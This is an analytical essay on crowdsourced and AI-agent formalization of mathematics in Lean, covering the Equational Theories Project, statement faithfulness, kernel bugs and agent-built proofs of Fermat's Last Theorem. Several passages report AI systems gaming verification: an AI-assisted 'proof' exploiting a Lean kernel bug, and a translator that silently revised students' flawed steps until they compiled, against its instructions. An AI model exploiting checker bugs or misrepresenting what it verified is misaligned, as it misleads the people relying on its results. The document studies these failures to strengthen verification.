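Comparing projects that used Lean is another way to separate the effect of the checker from the effect of the problem. The PFR project and the Liquid Tensor Experiment both used Lean to formalize a proof that mathematicians had already written, but very different groups of people worked on them.

Even the PFR formalization, which volunteers finished in three weeks, started slowly. The proof relies on Shannon entropy, a measure of how much information a random quantity carries, and Lean lacked a convenient set of lemmas about it. Bolan and colleagues recall that participants spent significant effort in the first few days settling on a framework. In the Equational Theories Project, volunteers needed little more than the definition of a magma to start.

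The Liquid Tensor Experiment began because Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, had doubts about a difficult proof he had written with Dustin Clausen. Their theorem concerns "liquid" vector spaces, which are meant to bring analysis within reach of algebraic methods. In December 2020 Scholze challenged Lean users to check the proof, and a group led by Johan Commelin finished in July 2022. (The Simons Foundation dates the request to summer 2021, but by then the group had verified the step that worried Scholze most.) Much of the background was missing from Lean's library, so the work suited people who knew both Lean and a lot of advanced algebra.

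| Project | Starting point | Who took part | Duration | How work was divided | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy Beaver Challenge | Conjecture | Hundreds in discussions, 19 named authors | 2022 to 2024 | Contributors chose their own tasks | Reproduction and written proofs, then Coq |
| PFR formalization | Finished proof | Volunteers from the Lean forum | Three weeks | Tao recorded claims by hand | Lean |
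| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Finished proof, with doubts | Specialists led by Commelin | About a year and a half | Within the group | Lean |
| Equational Theories Project | Open questions | More than fifty contributors | September 2024 to April 2025 | Posted tasks and independent work | Lean |

Lean would have checked a stranger's contribution to the Liquid Tensor Experiment as readily as one to PFR, but it did little to help strangers understand what to contribute. They can work that out more easily when the pieces are small and self-contained, as the rival account predicts.

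### The authors' own explanation

Bolan and colleagues end their report with eight factors that seemed to help. They cite Lean as a reason for success in only one, as the common formal language among the project's shared platforms. However, the same chapter credits Lean along with collaboration, so they do not themselves hold the view that problem choice and organisation matter more than the checker.

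Several of the factors don't need a proof assistant. The first is a definite end point with a numerical measure of progress. The Busy Beaver Challenge also had this, and according to its report, the falling count clearly stimulated collaboration. Maxime Rinoldo, a software developer with no higher education in mathematics, wrote in Tao's log that he had found the Equational Theories Project "surprisingly addictive" to follow for the same reason. The second is a wide range of difficulty. An idea that failed on the hardest implications often settled some easier ones, so contributors still got a result and learned where the idea worked. In a traditional project to prove one hard theorem, half a proof is usually of very little use.

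The work would also mostly still divide into independent parts without Lean. A multiplication table that satisfies one law and breaks another is useful regardless of what else people have proved. Lean makes it safer to build on somebody else's lemma without understanding its proof, but the structure of the problem already kept chains of such dependencies short.

The report also lists low prerequisites, but Lean was partly an obstacle here. Matthew Bolan, the report's first author, knew no Lean and followed the discussion for quite a while before a problem in pure group theory drew him in. In *1076 !=> 3*, Pace Nielsen (2024) posted a finished argument and said he did not know how to ask somebody to "Leanify" it. The project let people specialise, so that one could find a proof and another could translate it, but a backlog of untranslated proofs soon built up. On 10 November 2024, in *713,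 1289, 1447*, Tao (2024) counted 61 implications with informal proofs but no Lean proofs, and only two that were still unresolved, not counting mirror images. Mario Carneiro worried that the people with the ideas would get bored and leave before anybody wrote down the details. The last translation was not finished until the following April.

Two other factors on the list are custom web pages and ready-made automated theorem provers. Neither depends on Lean, and converting the provers' output into Lean sometimes took a lot of extra work.

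Openness to new techniques is the factor that gains most from a checker. Reviewers find it hard to judge a method they have never seen, so a cautious organiser without a checker might reasonably reject it. The Busy Beaver Challenge was just as open, but it had to find another volunteer to reproduce each new decider.

So most of the list would hold without a proof assistant. But the people who wrote it were generalising from one success of their own, and they left out at least one obvious advantage, Tao's ability to attract attention. When participants discussed the project's sudden growth, Carneiro remarked that Tao "is good at making big splashes".

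### What maintainers did

Lean checked the proofs, but the organisers still had plenty to do. They welcomed newcomers, turned discussions into tasks, repaired the automation, helped people who were stuck and kept a log. They also reviewed code that Lean had already accepted, because a valid proof can still break at the next software update. Bolan and colleagues compare the role to that of a principal investigator or senior postdoctoral researcher in a large experiment. Maintainers have to understand the whole project well enough to make technical decisions, and they have little time left for their own mathematics.

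The project began with three maintainers and soon had four, which was still too few. By the third day Shreyas Srinivas was poring over huge pull requests. After two and a half weeks he wrote that maintenance is "a full time job", and that he had just had his first day or two without having to review code and deal with urgent problems.

The shortage affected the code. Contributors developed a theory of free magmas before realising that Mathlib already had one, and by then nobody thought switching was worth the effort. Somebody also put all 4,694 laws in a single file, and Vlad Tsyrklevich, who was running large searches, found that it took a minute to load on his computer. The paper suggests that a larger team at the start would have reviewed such decisions properly.

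Other problems were outside what Lean checks. In the first week, a reporting error made it look as if the project had proved or conjectured 99.958% of the answers, when the true figure was about 95%. Tao admitted that he regularly broke the shared code until he set up a rule that made everyone, including himself, wait for the automatic tests. Srinivas noticed that the format favoured quick people, because others had already taken and finished most tasks before slower people could start them.

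Tao concluded in October 2024 that any larger project would need paid maintainers. Carneiro objected that Mathlib was larger and had run for years mainly on volunteers, because some of its contributors became maintainers. Tao withdrew the idea of a hard limit. Srinivas replied that contributors take time to become maintainers, and that a project lasting a few weeks has to start with good ones. His point applies to most crowdsourced problems, since a crowd that forms quickly can't wait for its members to become experienced reviewers.

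The Busy Beaver Challenge needed similar people, whom it called "research maintainers". Their main task was to keep track of what the group knew, since its members had exchanged about 135,000 chat messages. Many newcomers still reported feeling overwhelmed. Both projects relied on a few organisers, whether or not they were using a proof assistant.

### A small core inside the crowd

The number of participants is a poor guide to who did the work. The Busy Beaver website has had more than 45,000 visitors. The chat server has about 1,300 members, of whom about 400 have ever posted and 100 are active in a given month. The paper has 19 named authors, and two people, mxdys and Kądziołka, mainly drove the formal verification.

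In the Equational Theories Project, a few programs settled most of the easier implications. Nicholas Carlini posted 19,000 automatically generated proofs two days after the launch and raised the total to 54,000 within an hour and a half. A week later the project had settled 99.866% of the implications, largely thanks to a run of the prover Vampire. Some single submissions added tens of thousands of lines of code, so line counts would be a poor measure of effort.

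The hardest work was also concentrated, but in a few people. In *Crowdsourcing the proof of 1729 != 817*, Tao (2025) tried to share out the last and most difficult refutation by dividing it into tasks that anybody could claim. Bernhard Reinke completed one within two days and Srinivas took on a major theorem, but Tao completed most of the others himself over the next fortnight. On 31 March he split three small tasks off the largest remaining piece, and explained that a volunteer could do the first without knowing the difficult details around it. The organiser still did most of the work, even though the project had a checker and carefully divided tasks.

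*Collaboration and Innovation in the Equational Theories Project* (Petracci 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Bologna, describes another of the hardest cases, proving that E1516 does not imply E255. Marco Petracci formalized the proof with Lorenzo Luccioli and Pietro Monticone, starting from code that Reinke had written for a different implication. In Brox's thread, Srinivas corrected the thesis's account of who had designed the task system, saying that he had come up with the idea and written the specification, and that Monticone had written most of the scripts, without which the project "would not have functioned at all".

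The wider crowd still matters. Zoltan Kocsis tried for days to find counterexamples for one law, E65, and failed. He mentioned it to Daniel Weber, and the problem then attracted Joseph Myers, Pace Nielsen, Will Sawin and Tao. Tao eventually built a model, and the techniques the group developed became essential to many later refutations. The crowd's main value may be that it lets a small core like this form on its own, which would make an open invitation useful even if most people who accept it do very little.

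### What successful cases can show

It is hard to draw firm conclusions from so few projects. At the end of 2024, Rute (2024) asked in a Lean forum thread, *Using ITPs for large scale collaborations*, how far anyone had tested this kind of collaboration on new mathematics rather than known proofs. The one reply named only the Equational Theories Project. The Busy Beaver Challenge is a second case, though it adopted its checker late.

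Nobody has run the same project both with and without a proof assistant. The Equational Theories Project had a checker, a suitable problem, a famous leader and capable maintainers, so its success doesn't show which of these it needed. The main accounts also come from participants, and people are much more likely to write a long report on a project that worked than on one that failed.

Failures inside the successful projects are more informative, because the people and tools stay roughly the same while the problem changes. The Equational Theories contributors had Lean, their web pages and months of practice, but could not settle whether E677 implies E255 for finite magmas. The Busy Beaver group moved on to six-state machines and formalized most of its new deciders in Coq, but 1,214 of about 33 billion machines were still undecided when Blanchard and colleagues wrote their report.

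One of those machines, called Antihydra, shows what stopped them. It computes a sequence that begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, where each even number n is followed by 3n/2 and each odd number n by (3n − 1)/2. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A rough probability estimate suggests this is extremely unlikely, but proving that it never happens looks about as hard as the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a similar rule. More volunteers and a better checker would probably not help much, because the question does not break into smaller ones.

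These cases support the rival account's claim about problem choice quite well, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a project with a good problem could do without a checker.

### The errors that Lean found

The best reply in the checker's favour is that many of the informal proofs in the Equational Theories Project had "non-trivial errors", according to Bolan and colleagues. Pace Nielsen wrote that he had triple-checked the argument he wanted somebody to formalize, then edited his message to say that he had fixed a few minor errors in its case analysis.

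The refutation that Petracci, Luccioli and Monticone formalized is a more serious example. Monticone (2024) opened the discussion in *GREEDY-GREEDY HYBRID* in December with questions about the written proof. By late January the three had found several problems in it. Luccioli called one easy to fix and thought a careful reader would have caught another. He thought a reviewer could easily have missed the remaining one, which was in a step that split into at least eight cases, some of which split again. The written proof discussed one case, which was fine, but two others failed.

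Andrés Goens, another contributor, then asked in Tao's log whether Lean had caught these errors or encouraged them, since people who expect a machine to check their work may check it less carefully themselves. Tao partly agreed. He said he would like to believe that, without Lean, somebody would have found the errors while writing up a much longer paper, but nobody had read this proof closely because everybody knew it would be formalized. He also blamed his own write-up, which described the construction as a long series of changes to a simpler one and was hard to verify in pieces.

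So the claim that only Lean could have caught the errors is too strong. The errors are also weak evidence about the danger of accepting work from strangers, since Tao himself had written up the faulty proof. They are better evidence that even experts make mistakes when an argument is very complicated.

Matthew Bolan's experience shows roughly where human checking reached its limit. When about ten equations still had implications waiting for formalization, he set out to read their proofs carefully, and he found the last few errors in the E1722 proof without Lean. He skipped the two most complex proofs, those for E1516 and E1729. Lean exposed the failed cases in the E1516 proof. While formalizing the E1729 proof, Tao found numerous misprints and a missing condition that the construction happened to satisfy. He thought that only an extremely careful line-by-line reading could otherwise have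 found these problems.

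## Whether a checked proof proves what was meant

Lean exposed errors in the Equational Theories proofs that their authors had missed, so people who credit the checker can reasonably say that a project needs less trust once a machine checks the proofs. The rival views first disagree about how much less. A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but somebody still has to check that this is the statement everyone meant. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey with Terence Tao among its senior authors, treats this "semantic review" as a separate job from kernel verification.

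### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who leads a long-running project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, gives a two-line example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural attempt to write that in Lean, equivalent to Buzzard's, looks like this:

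```lean
def FermatAttempt : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Lean accepts this definition, but the statement is false because ℕ, the natural numbers, includes 0 in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The version that Anthropic's system proved in September 2026 adds the assumptions that a, b and c are each greater than 0.

Nobody could have proved the false version, so anyone who tried would have discovered this mistake. A mistake that makes a statement weaker than its author meant is more dangerous, because the weaker statement is easier to prove and Lean will accept the proof.

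Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote such a statement. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis replaced the equation p + q = n with a condition that amounts to (p + q) − n = 0, which the primes 3 and 3 satisfy for every even n from 6 upwards. An online checking service ran the proof through six kernels, and all of them accepted it. Karazoupis then tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers and found that it added up to the right total only for 6.

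### Four questions to ask of a Lean repository

Buzzard published his post in November 2026, a month after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. By his count, 290 of the results came with Lean code. He describes two possible reactions. Some people might say that the papers with Lean code must be correct. Others might say that kernels have bugs and AI systems cheat, so the code tells us very little. Buzzard thinks the truth is in between, and that it depends on the answers to four questions, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes in full:

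1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The second question is hard to answer for a big enough project, even though it sounds trivial. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling a Lean file can run programs, and a program written by an AI system could in theory delete his files.

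For many of the OpenAI papers, nobody had yet worked through all four questions. Buzzard adds that he has no reason to expect the papers to fail.

### How often the statement is wrong

The OpenAI release gives the clearest evidence about research-level work. Buzzard found that in around 38 of the 290 cases (about 13%), the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open in commutative algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this "already an impressive achievement", though it is not the paper's headline result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise and described the files only as Lean code that goes with the papers. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete.

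These 38 are gaps in coverage, which a reader can spot by comparing the two statements. The count doesn't show that the other 250 or so statements are right. OpenAI has also retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code. That fits the view that Lean catches mistakes, but three papers are too few to be strong evidence.

In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) judged only about 43% of proved statements faithful, a much more alarming figure. They tested whether Lean could pick out the right answer to a school competition problem. A small 7-billion-parameter language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 378 problems. A second model of the same size translated the four most common answers to each problem into Lean, and a program searched for proofs. The program found 314 proofs, covering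 28% of the problems.

An automated check sorted the 314 proved statements into four groups. One person then audited by hand 45 examples chosen to cover the different kinds of outcome.

| Group | Share of the 314 | Result of the hand audit |
|---|---|---|
| True arithmetic identity | 40.1% | 6 of 6 faithful |
| True statement about divisors, existence and so on | 33.4% | 0 of 6 faithful |
| X = X | 22.9% | Not faithful |
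| Apparently false arithmetic | 2.5% | The automated check had misread them |

The second group is the most instructive. For a problem whose answer is 129, the Lean statement was that there is a number n greater than 125 with n = 129. That is true, and Lean proved it, but it leaves out everything the problem was about.

The 43% comes from weighting the audit results by the size of each group, so it depends heavily on two sets of six examples. Six out of six is compatible with a true rate as low as 54%, and none out of six with a rate as high as 46%. Bourigault and colleagues call the audit a diagnostic error analysis and warn that it is not benchmark-grade. The translator was also very weak by the standards of late 2026. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure as a reason to have people check statements. That conclusion is sensible, but the 43% is a poor guide to how often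 a leading system gets a research statement wrong.

Other audits give much lower error rates. *M2F* (2026) describes a system that formalizes textbooks. Its developers compared every theorem that served as a proof target with the original text by hand, because a model that reviews statements may miss the same errors as the model that wrote them. None of the theorems needed changing.

In *LeanSide* (2026), a system translated students' proofs into Lean one step at a time, and experts judged whether each translation was faithful. They found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (18%). In twelve cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so that the sizes of the multiplied matrices did not match. The step would not compile as written, and the system kept revising it until it did, which corrected the student's mistake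 even though the system was instructed to keep the student's meaning when it was wrong.

I think this result is more worrying, although the percentages are smaller. A mathematician who has a paper formalized usually wants to know whether it contains a mistake, and the translation was least reliable where there was one.

### When Lean checks a different proof

A machine-checked proof can also differ from the written argument it is meant to match. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid, and it published a Lean proof of the theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the Lean proof with the written one in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) and found that the two do not correspond. Lean's acceptance therefore supports the theorem but not the written argument.

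People use the term "autoformalization" for two different tasks. In the first, the theorem's statement is already in Lean, and the AI system only has to produce a proof that compiles. In the second, the system has to translate every definition, statement and proof in a text without changing the meaning. A proof that compiles in the first task does not show that the original written proof is right, because the system may have repaired a bad step or taken another route.

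For the second task, Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder, in a precise sense, than the halting problem, so no program can do it correctly in every case. This rules out a perfect general translator, but it is a much weaker objection to checking one particular statement. Similarly, the Busy Beaver group settled 181 million particular machines despite Turing's theorem that no program can solve the halting problem in general.

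The mismatch matters to somebody who wants to use a result from the middle of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but not to somebody who only needs to know that the theorem is true. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had one AI agent compare parts of Anthropic's proof with the papers behind it and a second agent challenge the first one's report. The final theorem is correct and the broad strategy is the classical one. But some intermediate results cover only Frey curves, the special curves that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would produce, while the papers prove something more general. Other results use different definitions from the papers. None of the differences Asher looked into turned out to be a mathematical error, in the papers or in Lean.

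### Axioms, disguised symbols and Comparator

Buzzard's third question is about code that appears to prove the right statement but doesn't. The simplest tricks, a hidden `sorry` or an extra axiom, show up in Lean's list of the axioms a theorem uses. An ordinary Lean proof uses at most three axioms, so any others on the list need an explanation. Of the three, one makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, one allows mathematicians to treat related objects as equal, and one is a form of the axiom of choice.

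The list doesn't catch everything. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave a two-line file that makes Lean interpret the plus sign on natural numbers as multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The proof is valid, since 1 times 0 is 0. The file compiles and passes lean4checker, its axioms are acceptable, and Lean prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. No kernel has made a mistake, but the reader has misunderstood what the plus sign means.

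Comparator, the program that matches a contributor's file against the organisers' challenge file, would catch this kind of trick. The challenge would use the ordinary plus sign, so Rute's theorem would not match it, even if the two look alike on screen. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, Comparator can also run the proof through a second kernel.

But Comparator doesn't check whether the challenge states the intended theorem. Karazoupis's version of Goldbach passed because he had put the faulty condition in the statement itself. The Lean file for OpenAI's paper 194 is also a Comparator challenge, and it states Corollary 5.4. A matching solution would prove the corollary, but someone would still have to open the paper to see that it isn't the main theorem.

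Comparator therefore helps most when the person who wants the result writes the challenge and a stranger supplies the proof. If the same AI system writes the paper, the challenge and the solution, Comparator still guards against tricks in the proof, but nobody independent has chosen the statement.

### A bug in the kernel

The fourth question was mostly theoretical until the summer of 2026. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It was worthless because it exploited a bug, but it contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel written in another programming language.

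*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains what had gone wrong. Lean lets users define a type by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for instance, might be a label and a list of smaller trees. The type "tree" then appears inside another type, "list", and the kernel handles this nesting by translating it into a simpler definition. Some types also carry a parameter that none of their members use. The translation dropped these unused parameters, so the kernel never checked them. Since Lean checks proofs by checking types, an expression with the wrong type in an unchecked parameter could lead to a proof of "false", from which every other statement follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

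A person writing ordinary Lean could not have done this by accident, because the part of Lean that reads source code does check those parameters. The exploit needed a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura rejects the suggestion that Lean should forbid such programs. He argues that a determined attacker has other ways around the source code, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

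On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of "false" and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says that the bug could be exploited even through Comparator, and it urges people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well. Patrick Hulin had found an earlier, less serious bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), that bug did not affect Comparator.

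### Whether a second checker helps

The usual defence against kernel bugs is to run the proof through another kernel. But Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and nanoda had just failed too. He thinks the deeper problem is that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle derives definitions like the ones behind the Collatz exploit from simpler principles outside the kernel, so a mistake there can't produce a contradiction.

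De Moura replies that nanoda had a different bug. It made the check that Lean's kernel missed but failed to check a name elsewhere, and Kumar's file exploited both gaps. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before the Lean report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the file. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. In the following days, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them.

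This answers Paulson's claim fairly well. Nobody had used those bugs in a published proof, but nanoda would have rejected such a proof. How much a second kernel helps depends on how it was written. Lean4lean, whose code for these definitions follows the official kernel closely, had inherited the Collatz bug. It has still been useful, because the attempt to prove it correct had already exposed an earlier soundness bug, as *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports.

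By October, de Moura (2026) had announced, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, a single command that rechecks a project with Lean's own kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that a standard form of set theory is consistent. Claude models wrote both the program and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which is a little circular, but a bug in that kernel would now have to affect this particular proof in just the right way to undermine the guarantee. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

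Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that when an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people who wanted to confirm it turned to con-leche. He also says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

The rechecking tools still can't keep up with the largest projects, and at least one Lean repository already has more than 50 million lines. Readers can also be fooled by something much simpler than a kernel bug. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a bogus proof next to the blue check marks that Lean's editor displays for a finished theorem. The fault was in a function for cutting up strings, outside the kernel's logic.

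On this evidence, anyone who takes the recommended precautions has little reason to worry about the kernel. An attacker would need matching unknown bugs in several programs, and Lean's developers fix such bugs within hours or days. No comparable tool exists for checking whether a formal statement matches what was meant.

### Reading the statements and ignoring the proofs

The usual remedy is to have people read only the audited statements, not the proofs or the lemmas inside them. Chen and colleagues, who built the formalization platform Prove2Me around this principle, explain that contributors can safely invent any lemma. Nobody can prove a false lemma. A lemma that is true but badly worded may be useless, but it can't make the main theorem false, because the kernel accepts that theorem only when every step below it holds.

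Auditing only the statement works best when the statement is short and the proof is long. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated with only natural numbers, addition, powers and "not equal", all of which Mathlib's reviewers have checked many times. A reader can audit the statement in a minute without reading the 13 million lines of proof. The fifth Busy Beaver value also has a short statement file, so a reader can skip the rest of the Coq proof.

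Reading Lean is also much easier to learn than writing it. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor taught their colleagues with a game, which they describe in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (2026). A language model wrote a theorem in Lean twice, once correctly and once with a subtle error, and the players had to find the error.

The remedy fails when the statement depends on a long chain of new definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom has proved this theorem in Lean, and the statement is only a few lines long. But most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, so the statement uses definitions from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard counts around 5,600 lines of definitions that a reader would have to check, and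 in November 2026 he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib in one proposed Lean version.

Long chains of definitions are risky even for good readers. Suppose each definition has one chance in a thousand of containing a mistake that the reader misses. The risk of at least one such mistake is then about 0.5% with five definitions and 39% with 500.

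Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. If a faulty definition had left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that let in something extra, since the theorem would then be weaker than intended and still provable. Proving known facts about each group, such as how many elements it has, would test for both kinds of error. Even Buzzard's kind of evidence is missing for a conjecture that nobody has proved or a newly written safety specification.

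Some mathematicians object to the remedy of reading only the statements. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this basically an appeal to authority. He does not think he knows a theorem until he has studied it and convinced himself. People who read only the statements deliberately give up that kind of knowledge. A project that takes proofs from strangers can probably accept the loss if its aim is to find out what is true.

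The Equational Theories Project had an unusually easy time with all this. Its one new mathematical definition takes two lines:

```lean
class Magma (α : Type*) where
  op : α → α → α
```

The first line names the type α of the elements, and the second gives the operation. Bolan and colleagues also numbered the laws by a fixed rule, so a reader who understands the rule can check the whole list with a program. Several contributors ran the same equations through other software, such as Vampire, before bringing the results back to Lean. If someone had entered a law wrongly in Lean, a proof would probably have failed to compile, which is how Bruno Le Floch later found the mistake in his own code.

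## Whether AI agents replace volunteers or equip more of them

If people need to read only the audited statements, they can accept proofs from anyone, and in 2026 most come from AI agents. An agent here is a language model that can run programs, so it can write a Lean file, read the error messages and try again until the file compiles. People disagree about what this means for the volunteers who used to write the proofs.

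One view is that open projects no longer need a crowd of human provers. Organisers appealed to strangers because no small group had enough hours, or knew enough techniques, to do the work. Now anyone with enough money can start dozens of agents. These work through the night, and they don't get bored and leave before the details are written down, which Mario Carneiro feared the Equational Theories volunteers would do. Organisers also have much less work, since they have no newcomers to welcome.

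The other view is that having to write Lean kept most people out, and agents now write it for them. Matthew Bolan knew no Lean, so he followed the Equational Theories Project for quite a while before joining, and Pace Nielsen had a finished argument that he couldn't translate into Lean. With a 2026 agent, either of them could probably have submitted a formal proof himself. Chen and colleagues, who built the platform Prove2Me, think contributors with an agent need no expertise in the mathematics either, so a project could use the general public's spare computing power.

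### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is the best evidence that a crowd of provers has become unnecessary. According to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a small team started the run in the early hours of 7 August 2026, and the agents proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on 17 August. The team wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Its members sometimes commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

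Dozens of Claude agents did the rest, running on an unreleased model that Anthropic compares to Claude Fable 5.1. They produced about six billion output tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 200,000 for each of the 29,511 theorems in the finished proof.

The agents also did work that the Equational Theories Project had left to its maintainers. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, but on the last day, one approved a false lemma because it had reasoned through a case instead of computing it. A second agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone had built on the lemma.

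The agents' wide range of techniques weakens one argument that supporters of open projects could make, that a crowd brings in techniques its organisers don't know they lack. On the fifth day, an agent could not classify certain geometric objects by the usual route, then used a theorem of John Milnor's that turned the question into simpler algebra. On the tenth day, an agent took just over two hours to complete a step that the group had expected to take weeks.

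The agents relied on earlier work by people. They used Mathlib throughout and adapted 106 files from two human-led projects on Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the larger project, points out in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the new argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards. An earlier Lean proof by Best, Birkbeck and colleagues covers the smaller odd primes.

Buzzard's project has £1 million for five years. He promised his funders only to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s, so Anthropic's proof goes much further. He is carrying on because he also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive document that lets people explore the modern proof, whereas Anthropic formalized an older one. Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem* still describes the project as an ongoing open-source effort by many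 authors, with funding until September 2029.

Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, a group at Peking University showed that such a project did not need a leading AI company. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a Lean proof that every closed three-dimensional space in which all loops shrink to a point can be stretched into a sphere. Grigori Perelman proved this in 2002–03 in fewer than 70 terse pages. The group mainly followed a book of more than 500 pages in which John Morgan and Gang Tian filled in the details.

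| | Anthropic, Fermat | Imperial, Fermat | FrenzyMath, Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A small team | Buzzard and other contributors | Three AI developers and several volunteer mathematicians |
| Agents and computing | Dozens of agents, six billion output tokens | People write and review the code | Agents running on commercial models |
| Money | No figure given | £1 million | Under $30,000 |
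| Time | 11 days | October 2024 to September 2029 | Half a month for most of the work |
| Aim or result | Complete proof, 13 million lines | Reduction to 1980s results, additions to Mathlib, a readable guide | Complete proof, 3.2 million lines |

Another four people, Ziyang Qin, Yuan Liao, Ayush Khaitan and Bennett Chow, released a separate Lean proof of the Poincaré conjecture on the same day as FrenzyMath. An open project with a public task list might have combined the two efforts. But a handful of people who can finish in weeks have less reason to look for partners, and duplicating the work takes much less effort than it did for the Kepler conjecture, which took 20 work-years.

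Both theorems already had published proofs, whereas the Equational Theories contributors had to find theirs. This objection was stronger a year ago. OpenAI's own models produced the 722 papers it released in October 2026, and agents also wrote the proofs in the semigroup catalogue of Araújo and colleagues. It is now hard to name a kind of proof that a project could get only from a human crowd.

### How Prove2Me divides up a proof

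Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, which its developers had designed for an open crowd. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab, concludes that agents' environments matter as much as the models. Two of Prove2Me's developers belong to the lab, and one of them, Tianyi Peng, also works at Anthropic and started the Fermat project. The lab therefore has an interest in this conclusion, but the contrast between the attempts is still striking.

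Chen and colleagues found that the obvious way to divide a formal proof, giving each agent a `sorry` to replace in a shared repository, fails at scale. A change to one lemma forces Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, and agents editing the same files interfere with each other. If a maintainer has to merge every change, the agents also wait in a queue.

A project on Prove2Me, called a mission, begins when a person, the captain, wants a paper or textbook chapter formalized. The captain's agent drafts the main theorem in Lean, along with the definitions it needs and a few important lemmas called milestones. The captain can correct this draft while it is private, and then has to confirm each statement individually. A moderator reviews the mission before it opens, and after that nobody can edit the statements.

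Anyone can tell an agent to work on an open statement on the platform. The agent submits a Lean file with a theorem whose type exactly matches the statement, or a proof of the statement's negation. The platform checks the proof by compiling the file, and people don't audit it.

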